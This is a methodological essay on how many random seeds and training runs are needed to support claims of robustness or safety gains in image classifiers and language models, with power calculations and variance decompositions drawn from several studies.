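Adversarial training is the more common way to make image classifiers robust. Each training step applies small perturbations to the images that are meant to fool the model, then trains it to classify the perturbed images correctly. This doesn't prove that the model is robust, so researchers measure robust accuracy under a particular attack.

*Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (Patil, Tuttle and colleagues, 2021) proposed SNAP, a method that adds learned random noise to the input during adversarial training. It was meant to help models withstand three types of attack, each of which limits changes to the image in a different way. The researchers combined SNAP with two existing adversarial training methods and ran each combination on CIFAR-10 with four seeds. The standard deviation of robust accuracy ranged from 0.41 to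 0.74 points across the three attacks. For the share of images classified correctly under all three, it was 0.29 points for one combination and 0.83 for the other.

SNAP's main gain was much larger than this. In the principal experiments, the share of images classified correctly under all three attacks rose from 15.0% to 35.6% with one form of adversarial training and to 29.6% with the other. Seed variation is very unlikely to explain a gain of 15 to 20 points. But Patil and colleagues repeated only the SNAP models, so the spread of the baselines is unknown. They also ran the attacks on only 1,000 test images. At a robust accuracy of about 34%, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the variation from seeds.

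More recent figures are similar. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained classifiers with three seeds and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at four perturbation sizes. Classifiers given conventional adversarial training with a ten-step attack (PGD-10) had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 46.95% at the first size listed and 11.48% at the last, with standard deviations between 0.20 and 0.54 points.

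The same work shows when such a small spread matters. It compared PGD-10 with N-FGSM, a faster method, and with N-AAER, which adds the work's own technique to N-FGSM. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the dataset.

| Method | First size | Second size | Third size | Fourth size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 22.68 ± 0.25 | 14.57 ± 0.09 | 10.30 ± 0.14 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
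| N-AAER | 22.93 ± 0.10 | 14.73 ± 0.24 | 10.35 ± 0.11 | 3.46 ± 0.14 |
| PGD-10 | 23.78 ± 0.08 | 15.61 ± 0.09 | 10.93 ± 0.05 | 4.13 ± 0.10 |

At the first three sizes, N-AAER beat N-FGSM by 0.05 to 0.25 points, no more than the standard deviation of one or both methods. With three runs each, these differences could be due to chance. At the fourth size, the benefit is clear, because N-FGSM failed completely in all three runs and N-AAER did not. N-FGSM's standard deviation there was zero only because every run failed.

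### Lucky seeds on new test images

If one seed gives a better result than the others, its model may really be better, or it may just suit the particular test images. The early evidence on this question comes from general machine learning and concerns ordinary accuracy. According to Le and Cao, in 2021 Picard used 50 seeds to train a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds were 0.5 points apart, a difference that researchers widely consider significant on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, according to Jordan, Picard found seeds that differed by 1.3 points, while the top two published methods have mostly been less than 1 point apart.

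In 2023, Jordan used his very large set of CIFAR-10 runs to test whether the models that scored highest were actually better. He split the 10,000 test images into two halves and compared each model's accuracy on both. After short training, models that did well on one half tended to do well on the other too. After 64 passes through the data, this link had almost disappeared. The quarter of models that did best on the first half scored, on average, only 0.02 points higher on the second half than the full set of models did.

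Jordan's explanation is that fully trained models make their mistakes almost independently from image to image. One image might be misclassified in 64% of runs and another in 39%, but failing on the first makes a model no more likely to fail on the second. If that holds for every image, the variance in test accuracy between runs is

(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i. After 64 passes, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. After four passes, it predicts 0.22 points, but the observed value was 0.56. The excess reflects real differences between the briefly trained models.

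For the longest training runs, Jordan estimated that the variance in accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would be about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points. But Jordan found large real differences between runs when training was unstable or when the test images came from a different distribution from the training images, and these exceptions matter for safety.

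Le and Cao applied the same kind of test to certified robustness, comparing each model's score on the first 50 images with its score on the other 50. On MNIST, the correlation between the two scores was at least 0.966 at every perturbation size. The higher-scoring models really were more robust, at least on images of this kind, and a larger test set would not have removed the spread.

The Mars correlations ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. A standard formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts a correlation r between halves into the share of the variance on the full test that reflects lasting differences between models. At a perturbation of 0.0006, where the correlation was lowest, the share is 47%, so the standard deviation of 5.9 points would shrink to about 4 on a very large test set. At 0.0009 the share is 85%, and most of the standard deviation of 11.8 points would remain. These figures are rough because,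 with only ten models, a true correlation anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive could produce an observed value of 0.311.

Le and Cao object to training several models and keeping the most robust. They argue that this treats the seed as a setting to tune, and that the chosen model may do no better than the others on new images. The second objection is strong for Mars but weak for the MNIST models, whose advantage carried over almost completely. Choosing the best of ten and then certifying it on fresh images seems reasonable for a developer who wants one robust model, but a researcher who reports the best of ten as evidence for a training method would overstate how robust the method's models usually are.

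### Vision-language models and worst-group error

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, raise the same issue when developers train them to refuse harmful requests. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) reports repeated results for one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, but the repeats come from sampling three answers to each test example, not from repeating the training. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded between 29.0% and 31.4% of the time against the original model and between 4.2% and 4.8% of the time against the version with additional training. Randomness in the sampled answers clearly doesn't explain that drop of about 25 points.

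The results for language models suggest that a new post-training seed could change such a rate by a few points, which could erase a small drop but not one of 25 points. This estimate extrapolates from text-only models. Images give attackers another route, and the spread on image-based attacks could be larger or smaller.

The robustness experiments above also don't measure worst-group error, the error rate on whichever group of images a model handles worst. Their standard deviations are for averages over whole test sets, and a single group usually contains far fewer images. For a group of 100 images with a true error rate of 20%, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of 4 percentage points, before any effect of the training seed.

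## How many seeds does a claimed safety gain need?

Comparing two training methods takes about 17 runs of each when the safety gain is as large as the standard deviation between runs, and about 6 of each when the gain is twice as large. Both figures assume a 5% chance of reporting a gain when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of the given size. Most of the safety-training experiments described above used two to five runs.

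### From the spread to a number of runs

Suppose a researcher trains n models with each of two methods. Each method's results have a standard deviation of σ across runs, and the true gain is Δ. The mean of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n. The difference between the two means includes the error in both, so its standard error is σ√(2/n).

If the methods are equally safe, the measured difference will still land more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in 5% of experiments, so the researcher announces a gain only beyond that threshold. If the gain is real, the measured differences scatter around Δ, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, that point has to sit on the threshold, which puts Δ at 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

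Δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

A gain half as large needs four times as many runs. Raising the power to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28, and 15.7 with 21.

The formula gives slightly too few runs, because it assumes that the researcher knows σ. A t-test allows for an estimated σ by raising the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.31 with five runs per method, or 2.78 with three. The table compares the number of runs given by the formula with the number needed for a two-sided t-test, and shows the power of the test with three or five runs per method.

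| Gain ÷ standard deviation | Runs per method, simple formula | Runs per method, t-test | Power with 3 runs each | Power with 5 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 64 | 8% | 11% |
| 1 | 16 | 17 | 16% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 9 | 29% | 55% |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 46% | 79% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 64% | 93% |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 78% | 98% |

### A worked case

The five Llama models that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned on Dolly had harmfulness rates from 0.73 to 0.82. The gap between the highest and lowest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 2.33 standard deviations, so a gap of 9 percentage points suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points (9/2.33). This estimate includes random variation in the models' answers, which would also affect a later comparison at the same temperature. It is pessimistic because it uses the widest such gap in their results.

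Suppose someone now proposes a way of fine-tuning that does less damage to safety. With a standard deviation of 4 points:

- a gain of 10 points needs 4 runs of each method;
- a gain of 5 points needs 12 (11 fall just short of 80% power);
- a gain of 2 points needs 64.

Using too few runs also exaggerates the gains readers see if they see only significant results. If the measured standard deviation is 4 points, a difference must exceed 9.1 points to be significant in a t-test with three runs per method, or 5.8 points with five. A real gain of 5 points can then pass the test only if chance makes the measured gain larger, or the measured spread between runs smaller, than it really is.

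Both the new method and the baseline need repeated training runs. A common shortcut is to run the new method n times and compare its mean with a single existing model. The standard error of that difference is σ√(1 + 1/n), which stays above σ however large n is. In the Llama case, it would stay above 4 points even after a hundred runs of the new method.

### The standard deviation is itself a guess

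All of this depends on σ, which three or five runs estimate poorly. For an estimated σ of 4 points, the next table gives the 95% interval for the true σ, assuming that results are normally distributed. The last column gives the number of runs per method that a 5-point gain would need if σ were at each end of the interval.

| Runs behind the estimate | True standard deviation (95% interval) | Runs per method for a 5-point gain |
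|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 to 25 | 4 to about 400 |
| 5 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 5 to 84 |
| 10 | 2.8 to 7.3 | 6 to 35 |
| 20 | 3.0 to 5.8 | 7 to 23 |

Small samples underestimate the standard deviation on average, so they tend to make an experiment seem to need fewer runs than it does. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, a tutorial on comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) calculated that, with the right standard deviation, detecting a gain of 0.9 standard deviations would take 17 runs per algorithm. With an estimate 40% too low, which five runs can easily produce, the same calculation gave 7. (They used a one-sided test, which looks for a gain in one direction only and needs fewer runs than a two-sided test.) With 7 runs per algorithm, the chance of detecting the gain would be slightly less than even.

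They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot study that estimates the spread, and then more runs than the formula gives. This is sometimes affordable for safety fine-tuning. At the price Fraser and colleagues paid to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca, 20 runs would cost about $350. For a method that changes pretraining, it's too expensive for nearly everyone, so a researcher has to use a standard deviation from similar work, which may be wrong.

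The formula's other input is the gain, and the pilot is a poor source for that too, because the difference it measures is also noisy. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends instead using the smallest improvement the researcher would care about.

### Five seeds and two copies of one algorithm

Colas and colleagues trained the same reinforcement-learning program on a simulated running robot in two groups of five seeds, then compared the groups as if they were two different algorithms. The first group did better, the 95% confidence intervals hardly overlapped, and a t-test gave p = 0.031.

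One such result doesn't discredit the test, which should produce a false alarm in one experiment out of twenty. In a more informative follow-up, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often each test found a significant difference between the groups. With five runs per group, a t-test that allows for unequal spreads did so somewhat more than 5% of the time, and a bootstrap test, which resamples the five scores in each group, did so about 10% of the time. Five scores are too few to represent the whole range of possible results, and Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 20. They suspect that the t-test exceeded 5% because the scores clustered around two values instead of one.

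They also give an example of the opposite error. Two variants of the same algorithm, again with five seeds each, differed by 1,382 points on the robot task, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The t-test gave p = 0.1, which many readers would take to mean there was no difference. According to their power calculation, five runs had a 51% chance of missing a difference of that size, and ten runs would have a 19% chance. With ten runs, p fell to 0.0037. Their calculation was again one-sided; the two-sided rule gives 13 runs.

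This evidence comes from small neural networks that learn to control simulated robots, a field known for noisy results. The same arithmetic applies to safety training, but we can't assume the noise is the same size.

### A 35-billion-parameter fine-tune

A more recent estimate comes from a large language model, though it concerns accuracy, not safety. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training data and recipes, they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured until then, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

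The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points. Using the formula above with 90% power, they calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would need about 11 seeds per method, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would need about 40. At 80% power, with the small-sample correction, the figures are 9 and 31, and they lacked the resources to run either.

As they point out, three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. With those limits in their formula, detecting the 3.2-point effect could take from 11 to more than 1,500 seeds per method. Their figures of 11 and 40 are therefore more useful as a warning about single runs than as seed counts to copy.

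One accuracy effect did reach statistical significance. Across 15 independently trained models, accuracy differed by 6.9 points between training recipes (p = 0.0008). Fifteen models were enough to distinguish this difference from chance, even though it was smaller than the gap between the best and worst seeds.

The number of runs needed also depends on what the researcher measures. In the same three runs, the models reasoned in Greek almost every time, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words. But the share of answers that lacked the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%. A safety paper that reports both harmfulness and over-refusal has the same problem, and it should use enough runs for the less stable measure.

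### Claims of no loss, and several claims at once

Many safety papers claim that a method makes nothing worse, for example that a defence that uses less compute is just as safe, or that a safer model refuses no more harmless requests than before. A non-significant difference doesn't support such a claim, because it can also result from having too few runs. Krishnamachari recommends naming in advance the largest loss that would still count as "the same" (the margin) and checking that the whole 95% interval for the difference stays within it. If the two methods are equal, the formula above gives the number of runs needed when the margin replaces the gain. With a standard deviation of 4 points and a margin of 2 points, that is 64 runs of each method.

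In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) describes withdrawing a claim that rested on one seed. The claim was an early finding that compressing a model's weights to a 4-bit format did not reduce quality. Verma withdrew it after rechecking past claims against the measured spread between runs. The same audit strengthened another claim, that training had made a model worse at step-by-step reasoning.

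Testing several measures further increases the number of seeds needed. Someone who tests twenty measures at the 5% level, when none has a real difference, will on average find one significant result by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With five safety measures, each must be significant at the 1% level, and the 15.7 in the formula becomes 23.4, so the experiment needs about 50% more runs. Choosing one main measure before training starts avoids most of these extra runs.

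### Pairing runs by seed

Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number of runs needed. The researcher trains a model with each method using the same seeds, takes the difference within each pair, and tests whether the average difference is zero. If a seed makes both models in a pair safer, that shared effect cancels out in the difference.

Krishnamachari gives the number of pairs as about 8 × (s/Δ)², where s is the standard deviation of the differences. How small s is depends on the correlation ρ between the two scores in a pair, since s² = 2σ²(1 − ρ). Substituting this gives

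number of pairs ≈ 15.7 × (1 − ρ) × (σ/Δ)²

Pairing runs by seed halves the number needed when the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5. It saves nothing when the scores are uncorrelated, and in a small experiment it reduces power, because five pairs give only five differences from which to estimate the spread. For a gain of two standard deviations and five runs of each method, an ordinary t-test has 79% power, while a paired test on uncorrelated scores has about 66%. Pairing five seeds is worthwhile only if the correlation exceeds roughly 0.27.

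Using the same seed number for two training runs doesn't guarantee that their results will be correlated. The two programs may draw random numbers in a different order, and after one makes an extra draw, their later draws no longer match. For simulations, Krishnamachari proposes generating the shared random material once, saving it and giving it to both programs, with a separate generator for each program's other random choices. In training, this would mean saving one set of initial weights and one order of examples for each pair of runs.

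There is little reason to expect pairing runs by seed to help much in long training from random weights. In Chang and colleagues' pretraining runs, sharing the initial weights or the order of the text did not make the models' failures detectably more alike. Rounding errors made paired runs diverge there, and two different training methods will probably make them diverge at least as fast.

The case for pairing is stronger when both methods start from the same base model. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the pretraining run contributed a standard deviation of 2.7 points to the non-refusal rate, and the post-training seed contributed 2.1. If the base model shifts both methods' results equally, its contribution cancels within each pair. The correlation between paired results is then 0.62, and detecting a 3-point gain takes 10 pairs instead of 22 separate runs of each method. Nobody has tested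 that assumption here. If the gain varies between base models, some of the variation remains in the paired differences, and pairing saves fewer runs.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, went further in reinforcement learning, where each model normally writes its own training data. To compare how two versions of one language model responded to the same training, they saved a set of answers and random rewards in advance and gave both versions identical copies, along with identical starting weights for the added parameters. They repeated this 16 times. In an earlier set of 55 runs, the seed also chose the test questions, so comparing runs with the same seed ensured that neither had drawn easier questions.

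By testing every model on the same prompts, a safety comparison can get that last benefit without matching seeds. Researchers should decide whether to pair before seeing the results, because otherwise they can try both analyses and keep the more flattering one.

### What a permutation test can show

A t-test assumes that results follow a bell curve, which you can't confirm with three or five runs. A permutation test doesn't need that assumption, because it measures how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the method labels were shuffled at random among the runs.

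In a permutation test with three runs of each method, there are only 20 ways to assign three of the six runs to the first method. The most extreme result is that all three runs of one method beat all three of the other. If the methods are the same, this has a 1 in 20 chance in each direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. The test therefore can't reach the usual 5% level, however large the gain is.

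For paired runs, the equivalent test flips the sign of each difference at random. Three pairs allow 8 combinations of signs, and five pairs allow 32.

| Runs per method | Smallest two-sided p, unpaired | Smallest two-sided p, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

Five paired seeds can't reach the 5% significance level with this test either. Four unpaired runs of each method can, but only if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

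With three runs, a sign-flipping test cannot give a p-value below 0.25. A t-test can give far smaller values, but only because it assumes that the variation between runs follows a bell curve. *RealGuard* (2026) trained safeguard models, which screen for harmful content, in three sizes with three seeds each, and compared them with an earlier safeguard called GuardReasoner. The score was F1, which combines the share of harmful items a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The mean gains were 1.21, 1.76 and 0.96 points, with t-test p-values between 0.004 and 0.007 before correction for the three tests.

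I think the t-test is closer to right here. The reported statistics imply a standard deviation between seeds of only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the gains are at least six times that. The test's weakness is that *RealGuard* treats each GuardReasoner score as fixed, although it came from one trained model. If GuardReasoner's runs vary as little as RealGuard's do, accounting for that variation doubles the standard error and the gains remain clear, but if they vary by a full point, the gains could be luck.

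### Failures that appear in only some runs

The calculations so far treat a run's result as the average plus some noise. But sometimes most runs go well and a few go badly wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret their three scores this way, as two normal runs and one that fell about 8 points below them. If they had trained with only the first and third seeds, they would have seen a difference of 0.2 points and concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

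If one run in five fails, three runs have a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of showing no failures. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the rate at which the chance of n clean runs in a row would be only 5%.

| Runs, all clean | Chance of missing a failure that affects 1 run in 5 | Highest failure rate still plausible (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 63% |
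| 5 | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 14 | 4% | 19% |
| 29 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 59 | under 0.1% | 5% |

A method that fails in more than half of training runs can still succeed in three out of three by chance. This matters for claims of reliability, such as "the defence survives harmful fine-tuning", when a developer will train once and deploy the resulting model.

Showing that a new method fails less often is even harder. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from one run in five to one in twenty, with 80% power, takes roughly 75 runs of each method. A yes-or-no outcome gives very little information per run, so it helps to find a graded measure that changes before the failure occurs, if one exists.

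Occasional failures can also make the mean misleading. In one of Mao, Yu and colleagues' experiments, which rewarded a model's answers to arithmetic problems at random, accuracy rose by an average of 26.8 points across eight seeds, from 13.5% to about 40%. Four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four averaged about 17% at most. A researcher who ran only three seeds could have had all three land in the lower group and reported no improvement. For results like these, the number of runs in each group is more informative than the mean.

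Some failures are obvious during training. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) trained one configuration of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with three seeds and discloses that training broke down in one of the runs. A developer would notice this and start again, so a mean over the completed runs fairly describes what the developer would end up with, as long as the paper says how many runs completed. A developer would not notice during training if a model trained smoothly but turned out to fulfil twice as many harmful requests, and dropping that model from the average would hide the kind of failure the experiment is meant to detect. Krishnamachari recommends writing down the rule for excluding a run before starting, never basing it on the main result, and treating crashes as findings.

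### Are three or five runs enough?

Researchers use three or five seeds by custom, not because a power calculation gave those numbers. Colas and colleagues note that every deep reinforcement-learning paper covered by one well-known review used five seeds or fewer. Comparisons of pretraining methods often use one. Krishnamachari suggests 10 as a practical minimum and 30 as comfortable, but his running example is a simulation of job scheduling, where another run takes almost no compute.

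A t-test with three runs of each method has 80% power only for gains of at least about 3.1 standard deviations, or about 2.0 with five runs of each. The table applies these thresholds to the spreads reported for safety training in the sections above.

| Set-up | Standard deviation (points) | Smallest gain detectable with 3 runs each | With 5 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO safety training, refusal rate (Lyu and Rahmani) | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
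| Certified training of image classifiers (Kaulen and colleagues, largest value) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| New post-training seed, jailbreaks (Chang and colleagues) | 2.1 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| New pretraining and post-training seeds, jailbreaks (Chang and colleagues) | 3.4 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| Harmless fine-tuning of Llama (Fraser and colleagues, widest case) | 4 | 12.3 | 8.1 |

Three runs are plenty for some claims, such as the published gains of 7 to 10 points in certified robustness. Five runs roughly double the power to detect moderate gains and, unlike three, allow a permutation test to reach significance. But for language models, even five runs are usually too few to detect a claimed improvement of 2 or 3 points in harmfulness or over-refusal, unless the researcher has shown that the spread between runs is unusually small in that set-up.

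Compute limits explain small seed counts better in some papers than in others. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) studied whether a model picks up a trait, such as a preference, from another model's seemingly unrelated output. It used five fine-tuning seeds per condition. Its roughly 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed took about 518 hours on consumer graphics cards, or about half an hour each, so ten seeds for the main comparisons would have been feasible. The paper instead covered a broader set of conditions, which is a sensible use of a fixed compute budget when the claim is general. It treats each trait as one repetition of that claim, so the results for any single trait don't need to be statistically significant. However, the five seeds share one generated dataset per trait, so the reported intervals exclude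 the variation that would come from having the first model generate the data again.

When even five runs are too expensive, a paper can still report a single run honestly. Verma accepts one seed for quantities that don't depend on how training turned out, such as the speed of a finished system measured over many prompts. Verma rejects it for a 2-point gain from training or for any claim that a method is stable. By that standard, one run can show that a safe model exists and can suggest a large effect worth testing with more runs.

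## Which stages should be repeated when only a few runs can be afforded?

Researchers should repeat the earliest stage of training that their claim covers. They need several base models to support a claim about pretraining data or about how a safety method affects language models in general. If the claim is only about how a method affects one named base model, repeating post-training is enough. Extra prompts and answers take the least compute, but beyond a certain number they barely improve the estimate for either kind of claim.

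### The error of a mean from nested runs

Suppose a researcher takes *a* base models, gives each of them *b* post-training runs, and evaluates each finished model *m* times. The squared standard error of the overall mean is

pretraining variance / a + post-training variance / (ab) + evaluation variance / (abm)

Pretraining variance is the variance between base models that differ only in their pretraining run. Post-training variance is the variance between post-training runs on the same base model, and evaluation variance is the variance between repeated tests of the same finished model.

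The formula divides each variance by the number of fresh draws from that source of chance. If a base model happens to be unusually easy to jailbreak, every model post-trained from it inherits the weakness, which affects all prompts equally. Averaging over many post-trained models and prompts gives a precise figure for that one base model, but this may still be far from the average over all base models. However large *b* and *m* are, the error can't fall below the pretraining standard deviation divided by √a.

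In the 150-model study by Chang and colleagues, the standard deviations were 2.7 points for pretraining, 2.1 for post-training and 0.15 for random variation in the answers. One model from one base therefore estimates its data recipe's average non-refusal rate with an error of 3.44 points. Unlimited post-training runs on the same base would reduce that error only to 2.7. The number of answers matters even less, since using one per prompt instead of 20 would raise the error only to about 3.50.

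Evaluation variance can matter far more on a small test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models on mathematics problems with 20 sampling seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 5 to 15 points and was highest on small test sets, where a single question moves the score by 2.5 to 3.3 points. If the evaluation standard deviation were 5 points and the training variances were those of Chang and colleagues, the error for one model would be 6.1 points. Averaging ten evaluations would reduce it to 3.8. Someone with a very small test set should therefore repeat or enlarge the evaluation before adding training runs.

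The formula also treats the set of prompts as fixed. If every model answers the same prompts, an unrepresentative set biases all the results, and more training runs do not correct this bias.

### One base model or three

The table shows the error that Chang and colleagues calculated for different designs. The computing time, in H200 GPU hours, combines their average figures for pretraining, post-training and testing a model with 1 billion parameters.

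| Base models × post-training runs on each | Error (points) | GPU-hours, training the base models | GPU-hours, using existing base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 3.44 | 780 | 32 |
| 1 × 2 | 3.11 | 810 | 64 |
| 1 × 4 | 2.93 | 870 | 127 |
| 2 × 1 | 2.43 | 1,550 | 64 |
| 2 × 4 | 2.07 | 1,740 | 254 |
| 3 × 1 | 1.99 | 2,330 | 95 |
| 3 × 2 | 1.79 | 2,430 | 191 |

Three finished models, each built on a different base model, have an error of 1.99 points. Three built on the same base model would have an error of about 3.0, by a rough calculation from the same variances. Reducing the error to 1 point would take 12 base models with one post-training run each. With fewer than eight base models, no number of post-training runs would be enough.

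These estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the single-model error runs from 2.96 to 3.88 points, and it is unclear from the data whether pretraining or post-training contributes more variance. The advice to use more base models holds either way, because spreading a fixed number of finished models over more base models never increases the error in the formula. Each new base model also comes with a new post-training run. Two base models with one run each give a smaller error than one base model with four runs unless the post-training variance is at least twice the pretraining variance.

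An error of 3.44 points matters because the data recipes differ by about as much. For every pair of the 25 recipes, Chang and colleagues compared each of the six models from one recipe with each of the six from the other, making 36 comparisons per pair. In 23.4% of all comparisons (95% interval 17.6% to 29.3%), the two models ranked in the opposite order to their recipes' six-model averages. The share was 45% for recipes less than 1 point apart and 0.6% for recipes at least 8 points apart. If recipe averages and errors are both normally distributed, using three base models per recipe would reduce the overall share of wrong orderings to about one in six.

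Measurements of over-refusal on harmless prompts have an error of 4.51 points with a single base model. Reducing this error to 2 points takes six base models, compared with three for jailbreaks.

The best stage to repeat also depends on whether the study measures how often models fail or which prompts they fail on. For results on individual prompts, the base model contributes 67% of the noise in a single model's scores, chance in the answers 27%, and the post-training seed only 6%. Repeating post-training is therefore very little help in predicting which attacks would work on another base model. Chang and colleagues examined pairs of jailbreak templates in which one led the other by 10 to 20 points on one model. A new post-training seed reversed the order in 2.2% of these pairs, and a new pretraining run on the same data reversed it in 25.3%.

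### What repetition costs

Pretraining takes by far the most compute to repeat. Each of Chang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter pretraining runs took about 745 H200-hours, or four days on eight processors. Post-training took about 30 hours per model, and writing and judging the answers took 1.9 hours.

Pretraining takes much more compute at 7 billion parameters. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models of that size on the same data with different initial weights. Each run used 256 A100 GPUs for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 A100-hours, and all ten took about 153,000. Testing one checkpoint on 13 benchmarks took 28 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the compute used to train the model.

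Once a researcher has paid for a base model, a few post-training runs on it add little to the bill. The number of post-training runs per base model that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is

b = √[(C / c) × (post-training variance / pretraining variance)]

where C is the cost of a base model and c is the cost of post-training and testing one model on it. With Chang and colleagues' figures, *b* is about 4. Two base models with four runs each cost a quarter less than three base models with one run each, and have almost the same error (2.07 points against 1.99).

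When suitable base models already exist, C is zero and each model should get one run. Chang and colleagues did this for most of their study. They downloaded 75 base models from DataDecide, which would have taken roughly 56,000 H200-hours to train at the speed of their own runs, and spent about 5,000 hours on post-training and testing. Their post-trained models are also public, so other researchers can use them to test new jailbreaks or judges across pretraining runs without any training.

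Branching a pretraining run near its end might produce different base models with less compute. Chang and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2026), who found that branches of one run that differed only in the last 1% of their training text refused differently after identical post-training. But those branches differed in their data, not just their seed, and the result doesn't show how much of the variation between full runs would appear between such branches.

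### When repeating post-training is enough

A claim about one named base model, such as "This method makes Mistral-7B refuse more jailbreaks," concerns a fixed set of starting weights that everyone who uses the method on that model will share. Variation between base models therefore isn't part of the claim's uncertainty, and the first term of the formula drops out. With a post-training standard deviation of 2.1 points, three runs give an error of 1.2 points.

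Much safety research fits this description. Fraser and colleagues, for example, wanted to know what fine-tuning does to GPT-4o-mini, a model they could not have pretrained again. They addressed that question directly with five fine-tuning runs.

Testing one base model is weak support for a claim that a method works on language models in general, because the size of a gain can depend heavily on the base model. Chang and colleagues' change of safety data reduced non-refusals by 24 points for the main data recipe, as described earlier, but by only 16 and 14 points for models pretrained on two mixtures of that recipe with another dataset. Each figure comes from three base models, and variation between post-training seeds is too small to explain the gap. The new examples did better with all three recipes, so the direction of the effect carried over better than its size.

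A researcher who wants to make the broader claim can post-train several public base models once each. These models usually differ in size, architecture and data as well as in their pretraining run, so the spread in their results will overstate the effect of the seed. But that wider spread is the relevant one for a claim about language models in general. If the budget allows only five post-training runs, using five different base models supports such a claim better than using five seeds on one model.

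### Varying several sources of chance at once

The advice to vary more than the seed for initial weights comes from general machine learning. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied five tasks: image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks with BERT, and predicting how protein fragments bind. They trained 200 times for each source of randomness, varying only that source.

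Bouthillier and colleagues found that the choice of data caused the most variance. They measured this by drawing a new random training set each time and testing on the examples left out. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, and changing the order of the examples had about the same effect as changing the weights. They also repeated the search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, 20 times with each of three search methods. On average, the choice of settings added as much variance as the initial weights did.

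Repeating the whole hyperparameter search for every run would be ideal, but few researchers have enough compute. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many of the other sources of variation as possible in each run. They report that this gets closer to the ideal estimate with 51 times less compute. This helps because, as with base models, anything that stays fixed across all the runs contributes an error that averaging can't reduce.

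Later results support the principle, but the details differ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed both the initial values of the added weights and the order of the examples in their Greek fine-tunes. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that papers usually quote. In Bouthillier and colleagues' classification tasks, by contrast, the largest source of variation came mostly from the limited number of test examples.

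Varying several sources of randomness within a single training run may add little beyond varying one, as Summers and Dinneen found with image classifiers. Changing the seed at one stage therefore probably captures most of that stage's randomness. Leaving an entire stage, such as pretraining or the choice of data, out of the repeated runs is more serious.

Researchers also disagree about which stage's seed changes results most. According to Chang and colleagues, earlier work on families of BERT models found that a new fine-tuning seed changed task predictions more than a new pretraining seed did. Chang and colleagues themselves found the reverse for jailbreaks.

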